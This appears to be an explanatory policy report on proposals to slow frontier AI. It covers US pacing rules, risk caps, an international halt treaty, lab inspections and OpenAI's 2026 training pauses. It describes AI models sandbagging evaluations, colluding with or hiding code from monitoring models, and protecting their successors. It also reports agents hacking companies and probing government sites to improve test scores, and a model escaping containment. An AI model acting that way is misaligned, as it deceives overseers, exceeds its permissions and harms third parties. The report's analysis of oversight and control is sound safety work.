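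Baker and colleagues are less sure that human inspectors would be enough. They agree that interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a large forbidden run, because it needs many people and chips, but one engineer adding a few documents to a dataset would be much harder to catch.

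A regulator or a pair of governments might also have something to hide. The public can check all of OPEN-1B's training only because Gensyn published the data and the checkpoints, including the final weights. Developers in AI 2040 keep their weights secret, so people outside the datacenters couldn't repeat the training.

The public could still hold the hashes. Xia and colleagues' full design, which their prototype only partly implements, uses a public source of random numbers to choose the segments. With a plain random draw, anyone could work out which segments the auditor was supposed to check and ask whether it had done so.

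## Proposals for the United States to slow its own companies

Plan A needs China's agreement, but the US government could start by slowing its own companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, gives four options. They wrote it in about a week after the employees' letter and call it less thought through than AI 2040.

The options are a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a cap on each company's assessed risk. Lifland and colleagues would begin with the pause because it needs the least preparation. They would then adopt either the compute shares or the ban on recent models, and eventually the risk cap.

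The AI Futures Project's writers are confident that the government should slow companies aggressively by the time AI reaches roughly the level they call Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive slowing should start earlier, but all of them want companies to try a milder slowdown now. They think the federal government could impose these rules with little setup. A reader of their post objected that no existing statute mentions limits on compute or capability, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years.

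### A pause and a budget for compute

The pause would also cover models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers and to leave any surplus chips idle. Auditors would mainly check that the chips were serving customers. A company could still stockpile AI-generated training data, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Progress might therefore be unusually fast just after the pause ended.

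A compute budget would let some training continue. In the proposal's example, each company uses at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. To comply, the company in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure would have to sell nearly four times as much inference or leave chips idle.

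Government or independent auditors would work inside each company, with a privileged employee's access, and check how it used its compute. Lifland and colleagues think that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice if the penalties for cheating were harsh enough.

The obvious way for a company to cheat is through a customer. An outside firm could pay to use the company's model to generate training data, then send the data back. The chips would count as serving a customer, but they would also be helping to train the company's next model. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone or train on their customers' conversations, and auditors would need reliable records of the training data to check that they complied.

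Safety research is harder to define than customer service because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and the company will understand the experiment better than any regulator. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have auditors check whether the company published the work, rather than whether it was really about safety. A company would gain little from discoveries that its competitors also received, as with AI 2040's total research transparency. The proposal assumes that some of the work would still improve capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

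Publication might also lead researchers to avoid experimenting on the company's latest models, because the results would reveal how those models work. Safety research on older models might be less useful. The proposal would let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for more exceptions. The safety share would start at around 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies spent it all on capabilities, and rise to 25 percent once the rules worked. Mowshowitz likes the idea of a minimum for safety but sees "obvious problems" in defining it.

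A fixed percentage also allows a company to speed up by buying more chips. If its compute grew tenfold, 5 percent of the new total would equal half of the old total. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure each company's best models, including unreleased ones, and change the shares if progress was too fast. It could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, along with private tests that companies couldn't prepare for.

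Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could respond by training a model further on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability. They could also use AIs to search the company's research for signs that someone had trained the model to underperform.

### Research with nine-month-old models

The ban on recent models would make companies wait nine months before a new model could do AI research or help with it, compared with the 14 days that Amodei promised. Lifland and colleagues say they have studied this option less than the others.

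They see several advantages in the rule. It would delay the point at which a company's research depended on AIs that could sabotage it or align the next model to themselves. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give everyone else more time to prepare. The rule would also slow companies most when progress was fastest. If AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming might accept the rule because they would expect it to hold companies back only a little.

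Besides checking when each model finished training, auditors would have to decide which of a company's AIs were doing AI research. This would be easy for tasks like speeding up a training program, which is AI research, or fixing the billing system, which is not. It would be harder if a company gave its newest model general programming or mathematics problems whose answers were also useful for training. Lifland and colleagues would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

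A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is also hard to say when training ends, because developers keep updating their models. If every update restarted the nine months, a company that fixed a safety flaw in an old model would lose the ability to use that model for research. If updates didn't count, the company could declare a model finished early and add most of its abilities later. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about whether alignment methods still worked.

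### A cap on risk

All these rules limit speed or what produces it, but speed is only a rough guide to danger. A company that moves quickly with well-contained models may be safer than one that moves slowly with a model it has caught scheming. The remaining option is to limit risk directly.

The government would require each frontier company to give several outside assessors the same access as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period, such as a month, would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company. A company whose figure exceeded the cap would have to reduce its risk, for example by slowing down, monitoring its AIs more closely, or withdrawing a model it no longer trusted.

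The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because a regulator can't learn from a disaster that nobody recovers from. They would read the company's safety case and ask what it would do if its next model turned out more capable than expected, or if a model tried to get unmonitored access to a datacenter. They would also ask who had the authority to switch the model off and whether that person would do it. A company could try to get a low estimate by hiding incidents, writing contingency plans it didn't intend to follow, or wearing the assessors down with arguments.

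They would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A billion deaths would be clear evidence, but governments might have lost the ability to intervene long before then. Lifland and colleagues prefer earlier signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own datacenter, though they admit these are vaguer and harder to agree on.

To illustrate the cap, they assume that going from Automated Coder to an AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of a takeover. They also assume that the United States could reduce this chance to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. With three frontier companies, they say, the cap works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

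If each company has a 99 percent chance of getting through a month safely, and the companies' risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover within t months is

1 − 0.99^(3t)

The combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, so the figure is right for a transition lasting about as long as it would at full speed. But a slowdown is meant to lengthen the transition. If it took 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60 percent, and to keep it at 40 percent each company would have to stay below about 0.57 percent a month. A fourth company would raise the risk over 17 months from 40 to about 50 percent. The regulator would then have to tighten everyone's cap, which would give the existing companies a safety argument for keeping newcomers out. If instead the companies shared the same flaw and could only fail together, the risk over 17 months would be 16 percent.

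Lifland and colleagues call a 1 percent risk per month "enormously high". The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent risk spread over the 730 hours in a month is nearly 14,000 times that limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

It also looks high beside the threshold in the economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), which would require regulators to act immediately if the risk of an extinction event within a year exceeded 10 percent. One company at 1 percent a month would reach 11 percent in a year, and three would together reach 30 percent. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a takeover might not kill everyone, but they are close enough to show how much danger the proposal's example would accept.

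Abaluck would have AI models make the forecasts. The models would have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, and could update their estimates as new information arrived. They would also forecast frequent events, such as model releases and test results, so that regulators could check whether events given a 10 percent chance happened about one time in ten. A good record on release dates would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that anyone could forecast a catastrophe that has never happened. According to Abaluck, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters, whose predictions would supplement the models' for now.

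Abaluck would also let work resume after a pause once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period, so officials wouldn't have to invent a condition in the middle of a crisis. A company that hid information could lose its authorization to train frontier models, and its staff could face criminal charges. Frontier models might also hide code from the forecasting models or collude with them. To make this harder, Abaluck would use forecasting models from several developers without telling the companies which ones, but doubts that regulators could prevent it entirely.

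### Choosing the weights

Lifland and colleagues do not specify who would set the assessors' weights, and those weights could determine whether a company may continue. The following invented example has two companies, three assessors, and a cap of 1 percent a month.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's estimate | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Birch's estimate | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Cedar's estimate | 2.0% | 0.4% |
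| Average with equal weights | 1.07% (over the cap) | 0.97% (under) |
| Average if Ash and Birch count for 40% each and Cedar for 20% | 0.88% (under) | 1.08% (over) |

With equal weights, Company X has to cut its risk and Company Y can carry on. If the government decides that Cedar is less reliable and reduces its weight to 20 percent, X can carry on and Y has to cut its risk. This happens even though no assessor has changed an estimate and both companies face the same weights. An official who knew the estimates could therefore choose the weights to help or hurt a particular company.

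The government could fix the weights before anyone made an estimate. That would help at first, but after a few rounds everyone would know which assessors tended to worry about which companies. The government could also drop the weights and use the median estimate, which is 0.8 percent for X and 0.9 percent for Y, so both could continue. But Cedar might be the only assessor to have found a serious problem at X, and the median would not reflect its warning.

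### Simple rules and official discretion

Lifland and colleagues think a well-run risk cap would be the best of their options, and it interests Mowshowitz most. One reason is that fixed compute shares slow progress mainly at fairly low capability levels. Extra time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AIs are good enough to help with safety research. A risk cap would also give companies credit for safer methods. For example, three companies might agree to use an AI design that was ten times less efficient but easier to control, because the design would lower the assessed risk of all three.

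Their main reservation is that a government could abuse it. A minimum share of compute applies to every company, so officials can't easily use it to punish one they dislike. A company might bribe them to ignore a violation, but an investigator could prove the violation by checking how the company used its chips. No similar check could prove that an assessor's estimate of 1.2 percent should have been 0.8.

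The risk cap has other weaknesses. Assessors who look only at near-term risk may give companies little reason to do alignment research that takes years. Assessors may also struggle to account for the wider effects of a company's progress, such as the danger that a rival will steal or copy its model. A badly run cap could displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

Compute rules also leave officials some discretion. Auditors would decide which safety research could stay secret, and someone would adjust the percentages as AI improved. A company with hundreds of millions of users could meet the 70 percent minimum far more easily than one that mostly did research, so a government could choose the number to hurt the research company. But it would have to choose one number for everyone and defend it in public, which offers some protection.

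Moving from simple rules to risk judgments would weaken that protection as AI improved. Officials and their assessors would have the most discretion when control of the most capable models mattered most. Lifland and colleagues accept this because they also think the late stages are the most dangerous, and they hope auditors will have time to gain experience during the earlier steps.

All of these options also depend on auditors keeping their access to the companies. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is voluntary, and another reader argued that a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then withdraw access once an audit might lead to restrictions on its training. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access.

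### The Institute for Progress's 23 measures

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes much less control over companies. Its report on the employees' letter finds good evidence that companies are automating more of AI research. IFP is less sure how much this will speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be, but thinks the government should prepare.

IFP defines pacing as a conditional plan. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous and set thresholds for them. IFP's illustrative examples are an AI finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption and a misaligned AI causing a certain amount of harm. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety research, defenses against AI misuse, or products for customers. IFP doesn't think automated research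 justifies such a response yet.

The report recommends starting now on 23 measures, including better reporting by companies, more government expertise, technology for verifying agreements, stronger cyber and biological defenses, tighter export controls, and talks with China. IFP chose measures that should be worth taking even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It also wanted to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

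Another of its criteria is that no measure should create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. IFP gives the example of concentrating power in a few companies, whereas Lifland and colleagues worry more about officials punishing a company they dislike. The 23 measures largely avoid both dangers because none of them would let an official order an American company to stop training a model.

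Most of the new capacity would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year, about 184 staff, and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Some of its staff would work inside AI companies. CAISI would write the threshold guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators, and it would plan how companies could move people and chips without going out of business. It could also pay companies for safety work, including by subsidizing compute for their alignment teams. An official could use that money to favor a company, though this would be much less damaging than an order to stop.

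When a company crossed a threshold, the guidelines would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources. IFP argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate the response, but it doesn't say how they should decide or who could overrule them. IFP's proposal therefore passes its own test partly by leaving the most dangerous power undefined until a crisis. IFP counters that an unprepared government would probably do something worse, such as banning new datacenters. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a Noahpinion blog post presenting the same measures, says it still isn't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the risk of counterproductive regulation.

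Lifland and colleagues agree with IFP that the government may be able to enforce rules on American companies without new technology, because it can threaten them with legal action. Agreements between countries need better tools, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on these tools. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop them, partly through a contest. Teams would make mock agreements about their compute and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching cheaters.

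### The China objection

Another reader told the AI Futures Project that its proposals would virtually hand power to China. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, China could build superintelligence first.

Lifland and colleagues reply that the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. They estimate that the lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American algorithms and train their models on the output of American ones, so they would have less to copy. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may have it soon afterward. If they slowed down and spent the time improving security, the American lead could grow.

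China might also decide to regulate its own companies. If it didn't, the experience of running a slowdown at home could still help the United States design an international one later.

The lead may be shorter than these estimates suggest. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released, so the full lead could be longer. But the claim that China would take a year to catch up depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, and nobody has tested that.

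IFP would try to lengthen the American lead over China, which it puts at about eight months. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that tighter export controls could raise this to well over 100 times, which would add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' output could add about seven more, according to an industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case, which would give American companies time to be more careful.

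Even an extra year doesn't add much safety at the risk level in Lifland and colleagues' example. It would extend the 18-month transition to 30 months, the length for which the combined risk was 60 percent. To benefit from the extra time, the companies would have to use it to make each month considerably safer.

Lifland and colleagues say that if China was about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again and the government could raise the risk cap. Someone would have to judge when that point had come. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how American and British government testers measured in July how well the Chinese model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But testers can only assess models they have access to. For secret projects, the government would have to rely on intelligence that the public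 couldn't see, and whoever interpreted it could end the slowdown by announcing that China was catching up.

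## A treaty to halt development and the body that would enforce it

A treaty could answer the objection about China by halting development in the United States and China at once. Four MIRI researchers published a draft of one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, that would halt progress in general-purpose AI until people can build superintelligence safely. The researchers think this could take decades, because nobody yet knows how to align such an AI.

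The draft has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law. Scher and colleagues also acknowledged that governments weren't ready to sign. Interest has grown since then. In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Fear of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

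### Limits on training and chips

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The table shows how long a small cluster of chips and a large datacenter would take to reach each limit.

| Operations | Rule above this number | 16 H100 chips | 100,000 H100 chips |
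|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | The developer must report the run and get American and Chinese approval | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴, for a new model | Forbidden | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

These limits are far below current practice. OpenAI used more than ten times the maximum to train GPT-4, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models on that scale, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could still run these models for customers, but the limit on further training would keep them from improving the models much.

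Since a large datacenter could exceed the main limit in an afternoon, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Members have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary, and submit a register of the chips. Owners keep their chips but need permission to move them. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owners must switch them off. The coalition also tracks new chips from the factory onward.

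The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in an appendix, which allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. If the appendix is right, most countries would be in breach for well over a year while they searched for these clusters. The governments in charge could then choose which countries to complain about.

### Banning research

Limits on training would not work for long if developers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the coalition. A single discovery can also equal about two years of progress, as the transformer did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold.

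The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many sites. Officials would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

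Each country would need an agency to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred people are essential to frontier development. In a footnote, they suggest governments could explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

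Some supporters of Plan A object that the ban would also slow alignment research. They would rather let researchers study the most capable models they can safely contain, partly because smarter AIs could help with the work. Defenders of the draft answer that safety teams could ask the coalition for more compute if they needed it. The draft lets officials authorize larger training runs for safety evaluations and other work they consider safe.

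That helps with the size of an experiment but not with its methods. Above 10²² operations, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Many alignment techniques are new ways of training a model, and some also make it more useful, so researchers would have to persuade officials to approve a technique before testing it above that threshold. If alignment is as hard as Scher and colleagues think, making every new idea wait for permission would be harmful.

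### Who sits on the council

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agree. Scher and colleagues leave the question of adding other members to negotiation, but they want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

The council appoints a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which coordinates inspections, tracks chips and defines restricted research. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the council can end it early. Either government can veto any CTB decision.

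Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a language model with 10²³ operations. It would report the run to the CTB and let CTB staff see all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then visit the university and decide whether to give written approval. Either could refuse or demand changes. The CTB could also pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities, and decide when it could resume.

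Brazil would have no vote on any of this. Its government could send a representative to the division that classifies research, attend a review conference every three years, and suggest amendments, but the council could ignore its suggestions. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them, so the United States and China could change Brazil's obligations without its consent.

In an emergency, the Director-General can change the limits on training, clusters or research immediately. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. This would let the CTB respond quickly to a dangerous new algorithm, but either superpower could let the stricter limit lapse by blocking approval.

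### Suspected cheating

If the United States suspected that China was training a forbidden model, it would notify China, the Director-General and the council. China would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the United States was still worried, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. If the council approved, China would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member country could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

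The weak point is that the council needs consensus to order an inspection. China sits on the council, so it could block an inspection of itself. It could also stop the council from finding it in violation. The United States would have the same protection. The procedure is partly based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty's council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it.

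The rules would be much more effective against countries other than the United States and China. If those two agreed that Brazil was cheating, they could inspect its sites, demand its chips and call for sanctions.

Enforcement between the superpowers depends on what each is willing to do alone. Both would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the CTB collects. The draft allows a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or bomb the datacenter. The member must try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. It must also explain its reasons publicly and stop when the threat is gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

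The council reviews the attack afterward, but if the United States or China were the attacker, it could again block a finding against itself. A dispute between the two would therefore probably end in the kind of bargaining Plan A relies on, though the fixed deadlines would give them a few days to talk.

The treaty would also let members attack countries that never joined. Replying to the objection that outsiders would carry on with development, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter a rival project. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders in most cases. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, which is a more accurate term than "agreement" for how it would treat non-members.

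### How the halt could end

The agreement has no expiry date, and none of its articles sets a test for lifting the halt. In the main text, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers might first need years of success and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to do the dangerous work.

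Scher and colleagues leave the decision to world leaders. Under the voting rules, either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to raise the limits, and the two together could end it over everyone else's objections. In the version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues cite a public statement calling for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement, but the draft treaty gives the public no way to grant or withhold that buy-in.

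The halt could also end if a member withdrew. A member must give 12 months' notice, then remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them unusable. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its chip industry under its rival's supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. They mention kill switches and datacenters in third countries as stronger options but leave them out of the draft.

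Scher and colleagues also say that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Most of the intelligence the leaders relied on would be secret.

### What outsiders could check

Developers would still decide how to sell and use their existing models, subject to monitoring. They could also improve their prompts, build products, and train small models freely. But governments would take over their most important decisions, such as when to start a frontier training run and what methods to use.

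Independent researchers could study existing models whose weights are public and run experiments below 10²² operations, but they would have no formal part in testing new models. CTB officials would test those in secure facilities and might give governments a summary. According to MIRI, the details would be secret by default, but the Director-General could publish them if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

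An outsider who suspects that officials are exaggerating the danger would have trouble checking. Suppose the CTB tested a model and then lowered the reporting limit from 10²² operations to 10²¹. A skeptical professor couldn't see the test results and would need the approval of the American and Chinese inspectors to repeat the experiment. If the experiment used a banned technique, even explaining the technique to students could be illegal. The professor could ask their government to complain, but that government might have seen only a summary.

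The same secrecy could hide the opposite mistake, where officials approve something dangerous. The draft protects whistleblowers who tell a government or the coalition about violations or serious extinction risks, and it offers them asylum. It has no similar protection for someone who takes evidence to a newspaper, and it does not clearly protect an official who reveals that the CTB has exaggerated a danger.

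There is good reason for the secrecy, since a paper explaining exactly why a new method is dangerous might also teach people to use it. Scher and colleagues compare their research rules to a US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

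AI 2040 makes the opposite choice, accepting some leaks to hidden projects so that outsiders can catch official mistakes. The MIRI draft could allow some of this outside scrutiny without publishing algorithms, for example by letting scientists who don't work for either superpower examine the CTB's tests and publish their conclusions.

### Whether the draft reduces authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers and datacenters. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company could build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. The treaty would prevent this and give societies time to develop better institutions.

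*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier paper from the same MIRI team, had already drawn this kind of criticism. A blog post, *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), called it an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warned that centralized surveillance and control would invite corruption and abuse. The critic objected to chip tracking, central datacenters and limits on algorithms, all of which remain in the draft.

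For most people, the draft's monitoring would be light. Very few individuals own 16 H100 chips, and Scher and colleagues mainly want inspectors to distinguish training from inference, which doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. AI researchers would have much less privacy. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, which shows that such monitoring is possible but doesn't show that it is safe.

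Another problem with the comparison to a company-controlled superintelligence is that it matters only if someone can build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do this, and expect a misaligned superintelligence to take power from everyone, including the people who built it. Their argument about authoritarianism is therefore strongest for readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are. If they are right about alignment, the main reason to accept the treaty's authoritarian risk is to avoid extinction.

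Their claim still seems plausible while the halt lasts. An official who abused the chip register would have only today's AI and would need many other people to carry out orders, whereas the owner of an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone. However, the halt doesn't stop governments from using existing models for surveillance. The draft treaty also allows lighter checks on sensitive military and intelligence datacenters, where abuse would be hardest to see.

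The comparison is less favorable at the end of the halt. If the two governments replace competing companies with one global project, whoever runs it could gain the same power that Scher and colleagues fear a company might get. They list concentration of power among the problems to solve first, but the treaty's articles don't require a solution before the project starts. The treaty would delay the danger, but whether it reduced it would depend on what people did during the halt.

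Delaying a treaty also makes its monitoring more intrusive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were probably too weak to speed up AI research much. They warned that once a model could automate much of this research, overseers would have to control what people used it for as well as what they trained. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of those controls on use.

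### Inspectors who can only read

Choussat and Khoja would put more of the monitoring inside the companies. Under their "whole-lab inspection", the American and Chinese inspectors would have read-only access to a company's records and would see about as much as its head of information security. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets a single inspector block a training run by withholding a signature.

Close access would allow more precise rules. MIRI's limits are based on the number of operations, so they treat an experiment that makes a model safer much like one that makes it more capable. Choussat and Khoja suggest inspectors could check what the jobs using the most compute were for. Inspectors could also check how long AI agents worked without supervision, or measure how much a round of further training had improved a model. Governments could then stop autonomous AI research while letting companies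 train models for use in medicine or to resist misuse.

Choussat and Khoja sometimes write as if the inspectors would impose these limits themselves, for example by refusing to let a company release a model. Inspectors with read-only access can't do that, so a government would have to give the order. The article doesn't explain who would decide if the two governments disagreed about what the logs showed. The MIRI draft specifies how such disagreements would be handled, but the result would often be deadlock.

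No team of inspectors could read everything a large company records. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use the company's own AI agents, or trusted AIs from elsewhere, to search the records for possible violations. Using the company's agents would be risky because a company that wanted to hide something could train them to overlook it, and a misaligned model might protect itself or its successors, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. An outside AI would be safer, especially if each government brought its own and the inspectors themselves also read a random sample of the records.

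Neither proposal gives the public access to what the inspectors find. Read-only inspection does give inspectors less power, because an inspector who took a bribe or had a political motive could hide or invent a violation but couldn't stop the company's work. It also has no Director-General who could change the limits overnight.

Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown needs only political will, but that may be the harder part. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues might preserve much of America's technological lead, although they say it would give that lead up. American companies could keep running the better models they had when it took effect, and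 Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. The United States might have to share those models or let China catch up before the halt began to get China to sign.

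## Companies that pause themselves and propose shared limits

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work twice in 2026 without waiting for a treaty or a law. Both slowdowns were short, and OpenAI decided when each began and ended. In November, the company proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become.

### The July breach and the August pause

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported.

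OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which attributes the new restrictions to the breach and to preliminary evidence about Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra seemed good enough at hacking that it might count as a "Critical" risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out better safeguards.

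OpenAI paused only some of its training. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many research jobs involving Astra or hacking stayed on hold after that, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

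OpenAI also said that before starting the largest run, it would do smaller-scale training and tests to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards, and "establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough, so OpenAI would decide that itself.

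A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But being told about a delay is a much weaker form of oversight than being able to inspect the company's training jobs.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. The mechanism that should have stopped it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the dates in its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

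The press gave a different starting point. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing on Friday, 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Perhaps the pause began quietly or grew in stages. Either way, people outside the company had little evidence beyond its own statements.

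Outsiders could see some of what the agents did on other people's computers, but that would not show whether OpenAI had stopped training. The AI evaluator Transluce said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. The affected agencies could also check their own systems, and the department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases.

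OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard "aspirational". It was still working on a framework when it resumed training three days later.

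In late October 2026, Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to continually test the containment. It also required a review before staff could use a research model and another before releasing it.

OpenAI replaced its failed stop mechanism with a more ambitious one. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including the task attempts a model learns from during reinforcement learning. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, model output stops too, so a fault should cause an unnecessary halt rather than let a model keep running.

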